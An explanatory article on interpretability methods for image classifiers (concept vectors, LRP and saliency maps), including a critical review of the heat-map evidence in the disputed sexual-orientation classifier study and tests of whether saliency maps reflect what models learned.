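Researchers at Google used counterfactual images to study a classifier that tells cats from dogs. *Explaining in Style* (2021) describes their method, StylEx, which trains an image generator using the classifier's outputs so that it learns to reproduce details that matter to the classifier. Some of the generator's many internal settings each control a single visual property. An automated search changes each setting in both directions, measures the effect on the classifier, and keeps the settings with the largest average effect.

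For the cat-and-dog classifier, the most influential properties included whether the mouth was open, the shape of the eyes and whether the ears were pointed or dropped. This is much better evidence that the classifier uses facial shape than a heat map on the face, because it identifies specific properties and shows that changing them changes the output. In a user test, people watched animations of the strongest properties changing and recognised the property 93% of the time, so the edits were fairly consistent from photo to photo. A setting could still have changed something less noticeable as well.

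These properties explain only part of the classifier's behaviour. Changing up to ten of the strongest properties reversed the label of 25% of the cat and dog photos, compared with 94% for a classifier of perceived age. It took 40 properties to reverse 94% of the cat and dog labels. The paper's explanation is that cats and dogs differ in many visible ways. A short list of facial features can therefore leave out most of what determines the label, even if every feature on it is correct.

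### Malamutes, huskies and people

Sometimes a model uses the face but relies on something else to choose between two similar labels. In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) examined how a network trained on ImageNet distinguishes Alaskan malamutes from Siberian huskies. Their method extracts six important internal patterns for a label and illustrates each with small pieces of photos. The pieces for the two breeds looked almost the same, and most showed noses, eyes, ears and fur.

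The researchers then looked for patterns that separate the two breeds. They trained a simple linear classifier on the network's internal activations and extracted six patterns from the activations on the malamute side. Three had not appeared before. They showed dog feet on grass, grass alone, and what looked like the tops of human heads.

To test the last of these, Herdt and Otero Baguer pasted a person into the bottom right corner of 60 photos that the network had labelled "Siberian husky". As a control, they blacked out the same area instead. The table shows the average probabilities:

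| Photos | Siberian husky | Alaskan malamute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.377 | 0.203 |
| With the person | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| With a black patch | 0.342 | 0.189 |

Adding the person eliminated husky's lead over malamute in average probability. Compared with the black patch, the person lowered the husky probability by 0.077 and raised the malamute probability by 0.076, so covering part of the photo does not explain the result. But the person came from a photo that the network had labelled "Alaskan malamute", and another person might have had a weaker effect. The averages also don't show how many of the 60 labels changed, and the researchers did not run the same test with grass.

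The dog's head can dominate an explanation of either label without affecting the choice between them. Let $h$ stand for the features of the head and $p$ for the presence of a person, and suppose that the logits are

$$S_{\text{husky}} = 5h, \qquad S_{\text{malamute}} = 5h + p$$

A map for either logit will mostly highlight the head. But the head contributes the same amount to both logits, and the difference between them is just $p$. Cat-and-dog classifiers with two logits can have the same problem. If eyes and fur raise both logits equally, both maps can fall on the face even though the background decides the label. A map of the difference between the logits would avoid this particular mistake.

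### Concepts instead of pixels

Concept-based methods try to identify the property directly. The best known is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, illustrate with zebras and stripes. It works as follows:

1. A person collects photos of striped things and a set of random photos. In one of the paper's tests, 30 photos per concept were enough.
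2. The network processes both sets, and the program records the activations in one chosen layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The vector $v$, perpendicular to its boundary, points from "random" towards "striped".
4. For each zebra photo $x$, the program calculates how the zebra logit would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction. If $h$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer and $a(x)$ are the activations, this is $S(x) = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v$.
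5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which $S(x)$ is positive.
6. The program repeats the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random photos, and rejects the concept unless the scores differ significantly from 0.5.

For a dog classifier, one could test "white fur" and "pointed ears" separately in this way, even though both are on the head. The score covers all photos with a given label, so it doesn't depend on a single picture. However, it counts only the sign of $S(x)$, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every photo gets the maximum score of 1.

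In TCAV's tests on two widely used networks, red was important for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues also tested TCAV on a task where they could estimate the right answer. They trained four networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were correct to varying degrees, and estimated how much each network relied on the captions by measuring its accuracy on photos without them. The TCAV scores for the image and the caption closely matched these results, whereas people who judged from saliency maps did little better than guessing. But the captions were at the bottom of the photos, so the experiment did not test whether TCAV can separate two properties in the same place.

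TCAV can only test concepts that somebody thinks of. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, extract them automatically. Their method takes many random crops from photos to which the model gave the same label and collects the activations in a matrix $A$. It then looks for two smaller matrices without negative numbers whose product is close to $A$:

$$A \approx U W^{\top}$$

Each column of $W$ is a pattern of activations, which the method treats as a concept, and $U$ records how strongly each concept is present in each crop. To measure importance, the method randomly weakens the concepts and calculates how much of the variation in the output is due to each one, including its interactions with the others. It then draws a separate heat map for each concept. In one example, a network labelled a photo of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel", and an ordinary map did little to explain the mistake.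 CRAFT's two main concepts were dirt and what looked like ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

Concept relevance propagation, from Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, starts from LRP. Ordinary LRP passes relevance back through all the filters of a layer at once. The newer method keeps only the relevance of a chosen filter $c$:

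$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \delta_{kc}\,R_k\,\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

The factor $\delta_{kc}$ is 1 for units in the chosen filter and 0 for all others, so the result is a map for that filter alone. The method also finds the photos in which that filter contributed most to a given label, so a person can work out what the filter responds to.

Examining the filters can separate explanations that look the same on an ordinary map. When a model estimated the ages of three people, all three maps highlighted the area around the eyes. The filters corresponded to large irises for the child, visible whites of the eyes and eyebrows for the young adult, and wrinkles and tear sacs for the oldest person. Maps for a bird classifier almost always highlighted the head or upper body. For one woodpecker, the most relevant feature was the dotted texture of its plumage, although its eye and red stripe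 stood out on the ordinary map.

### What a concept can still mix together

A concept vector may represent more than its name suggests. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call this entanglement. For example, a vector for "striped" may also encode "red". If it is the sum of two directions, $v = v_{\text{striped}} + v_{\text{red}}$, then TCAV calculates

$$S(x) = \nabla h \cdot v_{\text{striped}} + \nabla h \cdot v_{\text{red}}$$

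For a model that uses only red, the first term is zero and the second is positive, so TCAV will indicate that stripes matter. Similarly, if most of the example photos for "pointed ears" show dark animals, the vector may partly represent dark fur. Using bright and dark animals equally in both sets of examples would help, but only somebody who already suspected fur colour would think to do it.

Nicolson and colleagues found entanglement in ordinary networks and in tests with synthetic images, where they controlled the colour, shape and texture of each object. In a skin-cancer application, entanglement made the results uninterpretable, and the choice of photos without the concept substantially changed what a vector meant. Vectors for the same concept can also have different effects in different layers and can depend on where the concept appears in the image. The researchers still consider concept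 vectors useful, but they recommend testing several layers and checking how related concepts overlap.

Individual filters have similar problems. Achtibat and colleagues describe four filters for the legs of dogs and other animals. Each responded to a different combination of fur colour (bright or dark) and hair length (long or short). Calling any of these filters "legs" would hide that it also depends on fur colour. Another filter seemed to respond to large eyes and flat noses in both Persian cats and pugs, so its activation on a face would not by itself show which animal the network had recognised.

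There can also be many filters to interpret. In one late layer of a network, a person would have to examine 58 filters on average to account for 85% of the relevance behind a prediction, and 100 to account for 95%. Switching off the 14 most relevant filters reduced the network's confidence by 85%, so examining fewer filters may often be enough. Achtibat and colleagues treat each filter as one concept for simplicity, but acknowledge that this is generally not true.

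User studies suggest that concept explanations help, though mainly with cues that also have a distinctive location. Achtibat and colleagues asked people whether a black border around a photo had affected a model's prediction. They answered correctly 80.9% of the time with concept explanations and 63.7% with Grad-CAM. The concept explanations included written names for the concepts. A program suggested these names, and the researchers improved them where necessary.

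Fel and colleagues had people study examples of a model's predictions and then predict its labels for new photos. For a husky-and-wolf model with a known bias, people were right 95.5% of the time in the last session with CRAFT, 84.1% with Grad-CAM and 62.9% without explanations. For a model that distinguished red foxes from kit foxes, the figures were 49.4% with CRAFT and 58.8% without explanations, and none of the methods tested clearly helped.

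More recent methods continue along both lines. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automatically finds concept vectors for each label and maps where each concept appears and how it contributes. It is designed to make the concepts purer by reducing the noise that comes from cutting objects out of images. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and Jackson, 2026) intervenes on the image. Given the name of a concept, it uses a vision-language model to find the concept in photos, masks that region and measures how the classifier's output changes, all without access to the classifier's internals. But masking a snout, like covering it with Zeiler and Fergus's grey square, removes all its properties at once, whereas darkening the fur step by step, as Penzel and Denzler did, changes mainly its colour.

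## What happened when a heat map was offered as proof that a classifier read human faces?

In *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation* (2018), Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski trained a classifier to tell from a dating-site photo whether a person was gay or straight. It did much better than chance, and they used a heat map to argue that it relied on the face and ignored the background. Other researchers later built similar classifiers that also beat chance. The dispute was mostly about whether the classifier used the shape of the face, since a photo of a face also records make-up, glasses, lighting and the angle of the camera.

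### From a dating profile to a score

Wang and Kosinski used 35,326 photos of white users of a US dating website. They processed each photo in four steps:

1. Face-detection software located the face. The researchers discarded photos with partly hidden faces or heads turned too far from the camera, and cropped the others closely around the face.
2. VGG-Face, a network that its developers had trained to recognise celebrities, converted the cropped photo into 4,096 numbers.
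3. A standard compression technique reduced these to 500 numbers, $z_1$ to $z_{500}$.
4. A logistic regression, which is a simple statistical model, gave each number a weight and calculated the probability that the person was gay:

$$P(\text{gay}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + \sum_k w_k z_k)}}$$

Training on sexual orientation set only the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$, with separate models for men and women. It did not change VGG-Face.

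With one photo per person, the classifier reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. AUROC here is the chance that the classifier scores a random gay person higher than a random straight person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. With five photos per person, the figures rose to 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women.

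An AUROC of 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of the people labelled "gay" are gay. In *Author Note*, a reply to critics last updated in March 2022, Kosinski and Wang give the example of 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. Of the 100 with the highest scores, 47 are gay and 53 are straight.

### 1,024 small masks

For the heat map, Wang and Kosinski took photos of 100 men and 100 women and covered one square of 7 by 7 pixels at a time. A photo 224 pixels wide and high has 32 × 32 = 1,024 such squares. For each square $p$, they averaged the absolute change in the classifier's output over the photos of one sex:

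$$M_p = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{n=1}^{100} \big|f(x_n) - f(x_n \text{ with square } p \text{ covered})\big|$$

In the heat maps, the face was red and the area around it was blue. In their reply, Kosinski and Wang write that the maps "clearly show that the classifier focused on facial areas (red) and ignored the background".

The first half of this conclusion has good support. The map comes from an intervention, so red means that covering the square changed the output, and an average over 100 photos is better evidence than one well-chosen picture. The averaged map also makes it less likely that the classifier relies on certain shortcuts, such as a small logo that always appears in the same corner.

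The evidence that the classifier ignored the background is weaker. Cropping had removed most of the background before the classifier received the photo, so the map covered only the face and the margin around it. The averaging also favoured the face, because the researchers had aligned the photos so that the noses were all in about the same place, but objects in the background were not. If every photo contained a revealing object beside the head, in one of 20 possible places, each place would get on average only a twentieth of the object's effect, while the nose would get its full effect.

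The mask was also too small to reveal whether the classifier relied on the photo's overall brightness. It covered 49 of 50,176 pixels, or about 0.1% of the photo, so blackening one square would lower the average brightness by at most a thousandth of the full range. The map would be almost entirely blue even if brightness determined every label. Google PAIR's small boxes missed the watermark for a similar reason.

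Inside the red area, the map doesn't show whether the classifier used bone structure, make-up, facial hair, glasses, skin brightness or the effects of camera angle. Wang and Kosinski averaged the faces that the classifier rated most likely to be gay or straight, and the resulting composites differed in several of these properties at once. The gay men had narrower jaws and longer noses, but also less facial hair. The lesbians had larger jaws than the straight women, but also wore less eye make-up and smiled less. A shadow on the foreheads of the straight men and the lesbians came from baseball caps.

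Wang and Kosinski acknowledged that the classifier used both fixed features and grooming. But they linked their results to the prenatal hormone theory, the idea that hormone levels before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape. That link depends on bone structure, which the map does not isolate.

They also argued for it using a second model, which estimated how likely each face was to be a woman's. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* describes how they treated this estimate as a measure of facial femininity and found that gay men's faces were more feminine on average and lesbians' faces more masculine. The estimate has the same ambiguity as the map, because eye make-up or a shaved chin could raise it, just as a narrow jaw could. It was also a weak predictor of orientation, identifying gay men in 57% of pairs and lesbians in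 58%.

### Seven questions about appearance

The most detailed early critique was *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, by two Google researchers, Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, and a Princeton psychologist, Todorov. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance, habits and sexual orientation. The answers matched many of the differences in the composites. For example, straight women wore more eyeshadow than lesbians, and gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight people. Among men under 31, those attracted to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, moustache or goatee than those attracted to men.

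The researchers then tried to identify the lesbian in pairs made up of one lesbian and one straight woman. If only one of the two wore eyeshadow, they guessed that she was straight, and otherwise they tossed a coin. This rule was right 63% of the time. A simple linear model that added six more questions, about make-up, lipstick, hair length, glasses and outdoor work, was right 70% of the time, almost the same as the photo classifier's 71%.

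So differences in presentation are large enough to produce a score like the photo classifier's score for women, but this doesn't show that the classifier used those differences. The survey recorded what people said about themselves, and some answers, such as whether a woman likes how she looks in glasses, are not directly visible in a photo. The essay also gives no equivalent result for men, for whom the photo classifier did better.

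Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also argued that camera angle could explain the differences in face shape. A photo taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the nose and forehead smaller. If straight men tend to hold the camera lower than gay men, their faces will seem to differ in the same ways that Wang and Kosinski attributed to hormones. The nostrils were darker in the composite of straight men than in that of gay men, which fits this explanation. But the critics inferred the angles from the composites rather than measuring them in the individual photos.

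### The replies

Kosinski and Wang reasonably expect VGG-Face to favour features that stay the same over ones that change, because it learned to recognise the same person in different photos. But the network's output still contains a good deal of other information. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues report experiments by Tom White, who trained classifiers on that output. One distinguished smiling from neutral faces with 92% accuracy, and another identified the heads turned to the right in 576 test images without a mistake.

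VGG-Face's output can also carry information about the background. In the dissertation *Where Do We Come From?*, Dawei Wang (2022) used software to cut the people out of celebrity photos and fill in the holes. A classifier trained on VGG-Face's output for these photos still distinguished men from women with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 1.00 for the original photos. The filled-in areas may have preserved traces of people's outlines, so perhaps not all of this information came from the background.

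A stronger reply was a classifier that never received the photo itself. Wang and Kosinski had software mark points along the contour of the face and on the eyebrows, eyes, nose and mouth. They measured the distances between the points in each part, divided them by the distance between the eyes, and trained a classifier on the results:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{\text{distance between points } i \text{ and } j}{\text{distance between the eyes}}$$

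This removes colour, skin brightness, the background and most of the information about make-up and glasses. With five photos per person, the AUROC was 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women. The contour of the face alone gave 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women. These results are much better evidence than the heat map that the shapes in the photos differ between the groups.

But the distances are measured in the photo, so they don't depend only on bone structure. Dividing by the distance between the eyes corrects for how far away the camera was, but not for whether it was above or below the face. The researchers accepted photos with the head tilted up or down by as much as 10 degrees. If the tip of the nose is 2 cm in front of the eyes, a 10-degree tilt moves it about 3.5 mm relative to them in the picture. A smile also moves the points around the mouth.

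The other main reply was a test on Facebook photos, in which the classifier did about as well as on the dating photos. This makes it less likely that the result depended on something specific to dating profiles. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues object that people choose their Facebook photos too. They cite an earlier study in which people identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from Facebook photos the men had posted themselves, but only 52% from photos posted by friends. Kosinski and Wang answer that human judges did no better with the dating photos than judges in past studies had done with standardised lab photos, though a classifier might notice differences that people miss.

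They also argue that the threat to privacy would remain even if the classifier used only grooming and lifestyle. They are right, so the paper's main warning doesn't depend on the heat map. The claims about face shape do need evidence that separates shape from presentation.

### Twenty-five blocks of colour

Leuner (2018), in *A Replication Study*, repeated the work with 20,910 photos of people from many countries. His photo classifier had an AUROC of 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women, and his landmark classifier reached 0.62 and 0.72. So the basic result held up in new data, although his classifiers did better for women, whereas the original had done better for men.

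The details of the landmark result replicated less well. In the original study, the contour of the face was at least as informative as any other part. In Leuner's data, the contour was the worst predictor or among the worst, the eyes were the best, and the nose was useless for men. His sample was younger and more ethnically mixed, which may explain some of the difference, but the result still weakens the argument from jaw shape.

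Leuner also shrank each photo to 5 by 5 pixels, too few to recognise an eye or a jaw. A classifier trained on these images still scored 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, about the same as the landmark classifier. With a single pixel per photo, the result was barely better than chance.

The blurred photos may contain a shortcut of their own. All the photos of straight people in Leuner's data came from one website, while about nine in ten of the photos he downloaded of gay people came from two other sites, one for gay men and one for gay women. If the sites processed photos differently, a classifier could partly have learned to recognise the website. Leuner mentions image compression as a possible cue, though its artefacts would hardly survive such heavy blurring. A difference in brightness or colour would survive it.

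Leuner then tested some of the critics' suggestions. He selected photos so that half of the gay men and half of the straight men had facial hair, and trained the classifier again. The AUROC was 0.67, almost unchanged. When he did the same with glasses, it was also 0.67. So the classifier can work, at least for men, without a difference in how often the two groups have beards or wear glasses. But a classifier trained on balanced data may learn to use other cues, so the original classifier could still have used beards.

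His test of head angles is less reassuring than he suggests. He reports that they are not correlated with sexual orientation, but for men the correlation with sideways tilt was 0.16. If the angles in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, this angle alone would give an AUROC of about 0.59. Sideways tilt doesn't change the distances between landmarks, so it can't explain the landmark result. The correlation for up-and-down tilt, which does change those distances, was 0.10 for women and 0.03 for men.

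Leuner also ran his classifiers on six self-portraits by the three critics, two of each person. The critics had changed their glasses, make-up, facial hair and camera angle to look more stereotypically gay or straight. Each classifier, including the one given only blocks of colour, assigned the same label to both photos of a person. Leuner puts the chance of this at 1 in 512, but he treats every label as a coin toss. Two portraits of the same person, with the same clothing and a similar background, would often get the same label from a classifier that had learned nothing about bones.

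### A frame two pixels wide

Dawei Wang examined the background directly, in work also published as *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022). He followed the original procedure with 31,762 photos from a single US dating website, which avoids the problem with Leuner's three sites. Then he covered the centre of every photo with a rectangle and trained a new classifier on what was left. He repeated this with 29 sizes of rectangle.

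With half of each photo covered, which hid most of the face, the AUROC was still 0.60 for men and 0.62 for women. With 96.7% covered, only a frame about two pixels wide remained, and the scores were 0.57 and 0.54. The last two scores are close to guessing and are notable only because so little of the photo was left, though Dawei Wang calls the effects large or even huge.

The table gives the AUROC for each kind of input, first for men and then for women. Dawei Wang's figures combine all the photos of each person.

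| What the classifier received | Wang and Kosinski | Leuner | Dawei Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped photo | 0.81, 0.71 | 0.68, 0.77 | 0.66, 0.70 |
| Facial landmarks | 0.85, 0.70 (five photos) | 0.62, 0.72 | not tested |
| 25 blocks of colour | not tested | 0.63, 0.72 | not tested |
| Expression, head angle, glasses and open or closed eyes | not tested | not tested | 0.55, 0.61 |
| Photo with the central half covered | not tested | not tested | 0.60, 0.62 |
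| Frame with 3.3% of the photo | not tested | not tested | 0.57, 0.54 |

The fourth row comes from 12 properties that Dawei Wang measured with face-analysis software. For women, these properties alone closed about half the gap between guessing and the result for the whole photo. Smiling was the most useful. A heat map would show a smile on the face, so these results are consistent with a map that is entirely red there.

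Dawei Wang also compared the brightness of faces and backgrounds. Wang and Kosinski had noticed that straight men's faces were darker in their composites and suggested that testosterone might be a cause. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggested outdoor work and a tan. In Dawei Wang's photos, straight men's backgrounds were darker too, by about the same amount as their faces. Hormones and tanning don't affect the background, so much of the difference probably comes from lighting, editing or the choice of location.

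Dawei Wang concludes that the background influenced the classifier. His masks don't quite show this, because he trained a new classifier for each size of rectangle. A classifier that receives only the edges of a photo has to use whatever information is there, even if one that receives the whole face might ignore it. The results show that the background contained information about sexual orientation, which the original heat map could not rule out. To find out whether the original classifier used that information, somebody would have to keep that classifier fixed and change the backgrounds or the lighting.

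### Later evidence

Kosinski and Wang list both studies as successful replications. That is fair for the classification, but neither study repeated the heat map or confirmed the explanation based on face shape.

A reanalysis by anonymous researchers also raises a question about the original scores. The statistician Andrew Gelman published it in his blog post *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, but had not checked the calculation himself. When the researchers shuffled the data that Wang and Kosinski had released and repeated the selection of photos, every AUROC was below 0.57. The released data also contained added random noise, although according to the accompanying notes this should change the results only minimally. Whatever the reason for the discrepancy, the higher scores in the two independent datasets suggest that the basic effect is real.

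Photos taken under controlled conditions would be a better test of face shape than dating photos. *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images* (2023), a later study from Kosinski's team, used standardised photos of expressionless faces and controlled for demographics, self-presentation and image properties. An algorithm could still predict political orientation. This design answers many of the objections to the earlier one, but the study tested a different trait and can't show which cues the 2018 classifier used.

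A difference confined to the face isn't necessarily biological. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) examined portraits that AI models had edited to make people look "gay" or "straight". Even with the images cropped to the face, the two groups were easy to tell apart, with a separability score of 0.85, compared with 0.52 for control groups. Facial expression explained part of this, since the score fell to 0.72 in a small subset with neutral expressions. Removing the background made almost no difference. Prenatal hormones can't explain the differences between these edited faces, because the AI models added them.

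## Does the map change when the model learns a different cue?

The dispute over the dating photos was hard to settle because nobody knew which cues the classifier had learned. When researchers know the cues, they can test a basic requirement for any heat map. If two models rely on different cues, their maps of the same photo should differ.

### The tag on the horse photos

In the best-known success, a heat map revealed a shortcut that nobody had planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photos. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises many small patches of a photo statistically. Both were highly accurate, including on horses.

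For the same horse photo, the deep network's LRP map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small tag crediting the photo's source. About a fifth of the horse photos had such a tag, which was distinctive of that category.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of the photos, which made the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" decision much weaker but left the deep network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its label from "car" to "horse".

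The edits show that the classifier relied on the tag. The map was useful because it suggested what to edit, and people rarely look through thousands of training photos. The comparison also supports LRP, because the results of the edits matched both maps. But the two classifiers differed in design as well as in the cue they had learned, so the difference in design could also have affected the maps. A stricter test would use the same network design and the same photos, and change only the link between the cue and the label.

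### One watermark, three training sets

*Feature salience* reports such a test with 4,800 cat photos and 4,800 dog photos. The researchers added a pale, translucent logo with some text to the upper part of the photos. It covered 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or about 12%. They made three versions of the dataset:

- In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark.
- In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
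- In the clean version, no photo had it.

They trained 25 networks of the same design on each version, using five random splits of the photos and five sets of random starting weights. The table shows the average AUROC:

| Training photos | Confounded test photos | Balanced test photos | Clean test photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clean | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

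The confounded models used the watermark, since their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer predicted the label. They had also learned a good deal about the animals, because they still scored 0.86 on clean photos. For comparison, the rule "watermark means dog" alone would score 0.80 on the confounded test photos.

The researchers then made two copies of every test photo, one with the watermark and one without, and mapped both with five methods. Two of these were Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients in a similar way. Two were versions of LRP: LRP-ε, which stays close to the basic rule, and LRP-αβ, which handles positive and negative contributions separately. The fifth was Deconvolution, an early method of Zeiler and Fergus that sends a signal backwards through the network and keeps only positive values. For each map, the researchers took absolute values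 $a_i$ and compared the average in the watermark area $W$ with the average over all $D$ pixels:

$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i \in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i} a_i}$$

A value of 2 means that an average pixel in the watermark area gets twice as much importance as an average pixel in the photo. If the maps reflect what a model learned from its training labels, the value should be high for the confounded models and close to 1 for the others. These are the averages for dog photos, first with the watermark and then without it:

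| Method | Confounded models | Balanced models | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36, 1.04 | 1.21, 1.01 | 1.72, 1.24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.80, 1.11 | 1.64, 1.04 | 2.31, 1.20 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79, 1.11 | 1.63, 1.04 | 2.26, 1.19 |
| LRP-ε | 1.84, 1.15 | 1.65, 1.06 | 2.17, 1.21 |
| LRP-αβ | 1.94, 1.00 | 1.62, 0.97 | 2.87, 1.15 |

Every method highlighted the watermark whenever it was in the photo, whatever the model had learned. The highlighting was strongest for the clean models, whose training photos had no watermark. The researchers also applied a simple edge filter, which subtracts each pixel's neighbours from the pixel and uses no classifier. It gave the watermark area a relative importance of 1.58 with the watermark and 1.05 without it. The results were similar when the researchers placed the watermark at random positions instead of a fixed one.

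Across all models, the presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training (the difference between confounded and balanced models) explained at most 3%. *Feature salience* concludes that these maps mainly reflect how much a feature stands out in the test photo. If so, a map could have highlighted the horse tag simply because the tag was bright and had sharp edges.

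The results of editing the horse photos still hold. Salience alone also can't easily explain the deep network's map in that study, since the tag was just as bright in that photo and the map highlighted the horse and rider more strongly. But a developer who had only the Fisher vector classifier's map could not have told whether it highlighted the tag because the classifier used it or because the tag was conspicuous.

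### The same photos with the numbers reversed

To test whether brightness or edges mattered more, the researchers repeated the experiment on the same photos with the colour code reversed, so that black was 1 and white was 0. The new models were about as accurate as the old ones.

For the confounded and balanced models, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermark area less importance when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more importance when the watermark was present, so those two methods seem to respond more to edges.

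A model with one pixel shows why Integrated Gradients can change so much. Let the score be $f = wx$, and let the pixel be bright, with $x = 0.9$. With a baseline of 0, which is black, the pixel gets $0.9w$. In the reversed code the same pixel has the value $x' = 0.1$, and the equivalent model is $f = w(1 - x')$. The baseline is still 0, but 0 now means white, so the pixel gets

$$(0.1 - 0) \times (-w) = -0.1w$$

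The absolute value is only a ninth of what it was, although the model treats the picture exactly the same way. Both numbers are correct. One measures what changes when the pixel goes from black to its real value, and the other measures what changes when it starts from white. A bright watermark is far from black and close to white. The reversal therefore shows that a convention for storing colours can decide whether a watermark lights up on the map, but it doesn't prove that Integrated Gradients ignores the model.

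A second experiment in the paper used lightness as the shortcut, which has no specific location in a photo. The researchers took 30,000 photos of animals and vehicles and stored each as hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal photos and brightened half of the vehicle photos. Models trained on these scored 0.97 on similar photos but 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the label, a much larger drop than with the watermark. Yet for four of the five methods, the share of importance given to lightness depended mainly on the test photo, rising when it was brighter and falling when it was darker, however the model was trained. The fifth method, deconvolution, gave lightness a slightly larger share in both darkened and brightened photos for the confounded models, and showed no noticeable difference for the other models.

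### How much of the highlighting was justified?

The maps of the clean models may be more accurate than they seem. These models scored 0.90 on clean photos, 0.87 when half of the photos had the watermark, and 0.85 on the confounded test photos. The watermark evidently changed their outputs, perhaps because it covered part of the animal or its edges resembled something else. A map that highlights the watermark is therefore at least partly right. *Feature salience* holds that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically linked to the label. That requirement is sensible for finding shortcuts, but a model can respond strongly to an uninformative feature, and an accurate map should show that response.

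The balanced models are harder to explain this way. They scored 0.89 with or without watermarks, but four of the methods still gave the watermark about 1.6 times the average importance. Such a model might use the watermark's pixels to work out what lies underneath. The watermark would then be a suppressor, an uninformative input that helps a model use an informative one. The absolute values could also be responsible. If some watermark pixels contribute +5 to the score and others −5, their total effect is zero, but on the map they add up to 10. The most direct check would be to compare each photo's logit with and without the watermark. The researchers had the pairs of photos needed for this, but the paper compares AUROC scores instead.

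The 3% figure also understates the effect of training, because it covers photos with and without the watermark together, and the large difference between those two groups dominates the variation. For watermarked dog photos alone, the published averages and standard errors imply that whether the training was confounded or balanced explains about 12% of the variation for Integrated Gradients and about 20% for LRP-αβ. So the maps did carry some information about what the model had learned. But a developer with only one model could make little use of it, because they can't tell whether a value of 1.8 is high without a balanced model to compare it with.

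Finally, the experiment used one basic network design and did not test occlusion, LIME, Grad-CAM or plain gradients. Three of the five methods it tested (Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε) roughly multiply a gradient by the pixel's value, which favours bright pixels from the start. The conclusion is well supported for the five methods tested with their usual settings, but it may not hold for the others.

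### Networks with scrambled weights

The argument about absolute values and black baselines goes back to 2018. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reported that networks with random weights produced maps similar to those of trained networks. They expanded the work the same year in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which describes this test:

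1. Compute a map for a trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random values and compute the map again.
3. Do the same with the layer before it, and continue until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

As more of its weights are randomized, the network soon loses its ability to classify anything, so a map that reflects what it learned should change. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did change. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, hardly changed, even when every weight was random.

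Integrated Gradients fell in between. In a photo of a bird, the bird's outline remained visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers. The map's absolute values stayed correlated with the original map's, but the correlation between the signed values dropped to about zero almost immediately. Most displays leave out the sign, so they don't show this change.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. On handwritten digits, their Integrated Gradients maps still showed the shape of the digit, and a person could easily mistake them for maps of a working classifier.

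Part of the reason is that convolutional networks respond to edges even without training. In a network with a single filter, the gradient at a pixel depends on which nearby filter positions are active. In a uniform area, the pattern of active positions is the same everywhere, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge the pattern changes, and the outline appears on the map. A photo of a dog has its strongest edges around the eyes, nose and ears, so a map that only traces edges can look like evidence that the model uses the face.

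### Objections to the scrambling test

In *A Note about*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to the earlier version of the work. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical image of a handwritten digit are black, so Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives them an attribution of zero. Two maps with so many shared zeros have a rank correlation close to 1, whatever the networks have learned. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. When they also kept the attributions' signs, they found no correlation.

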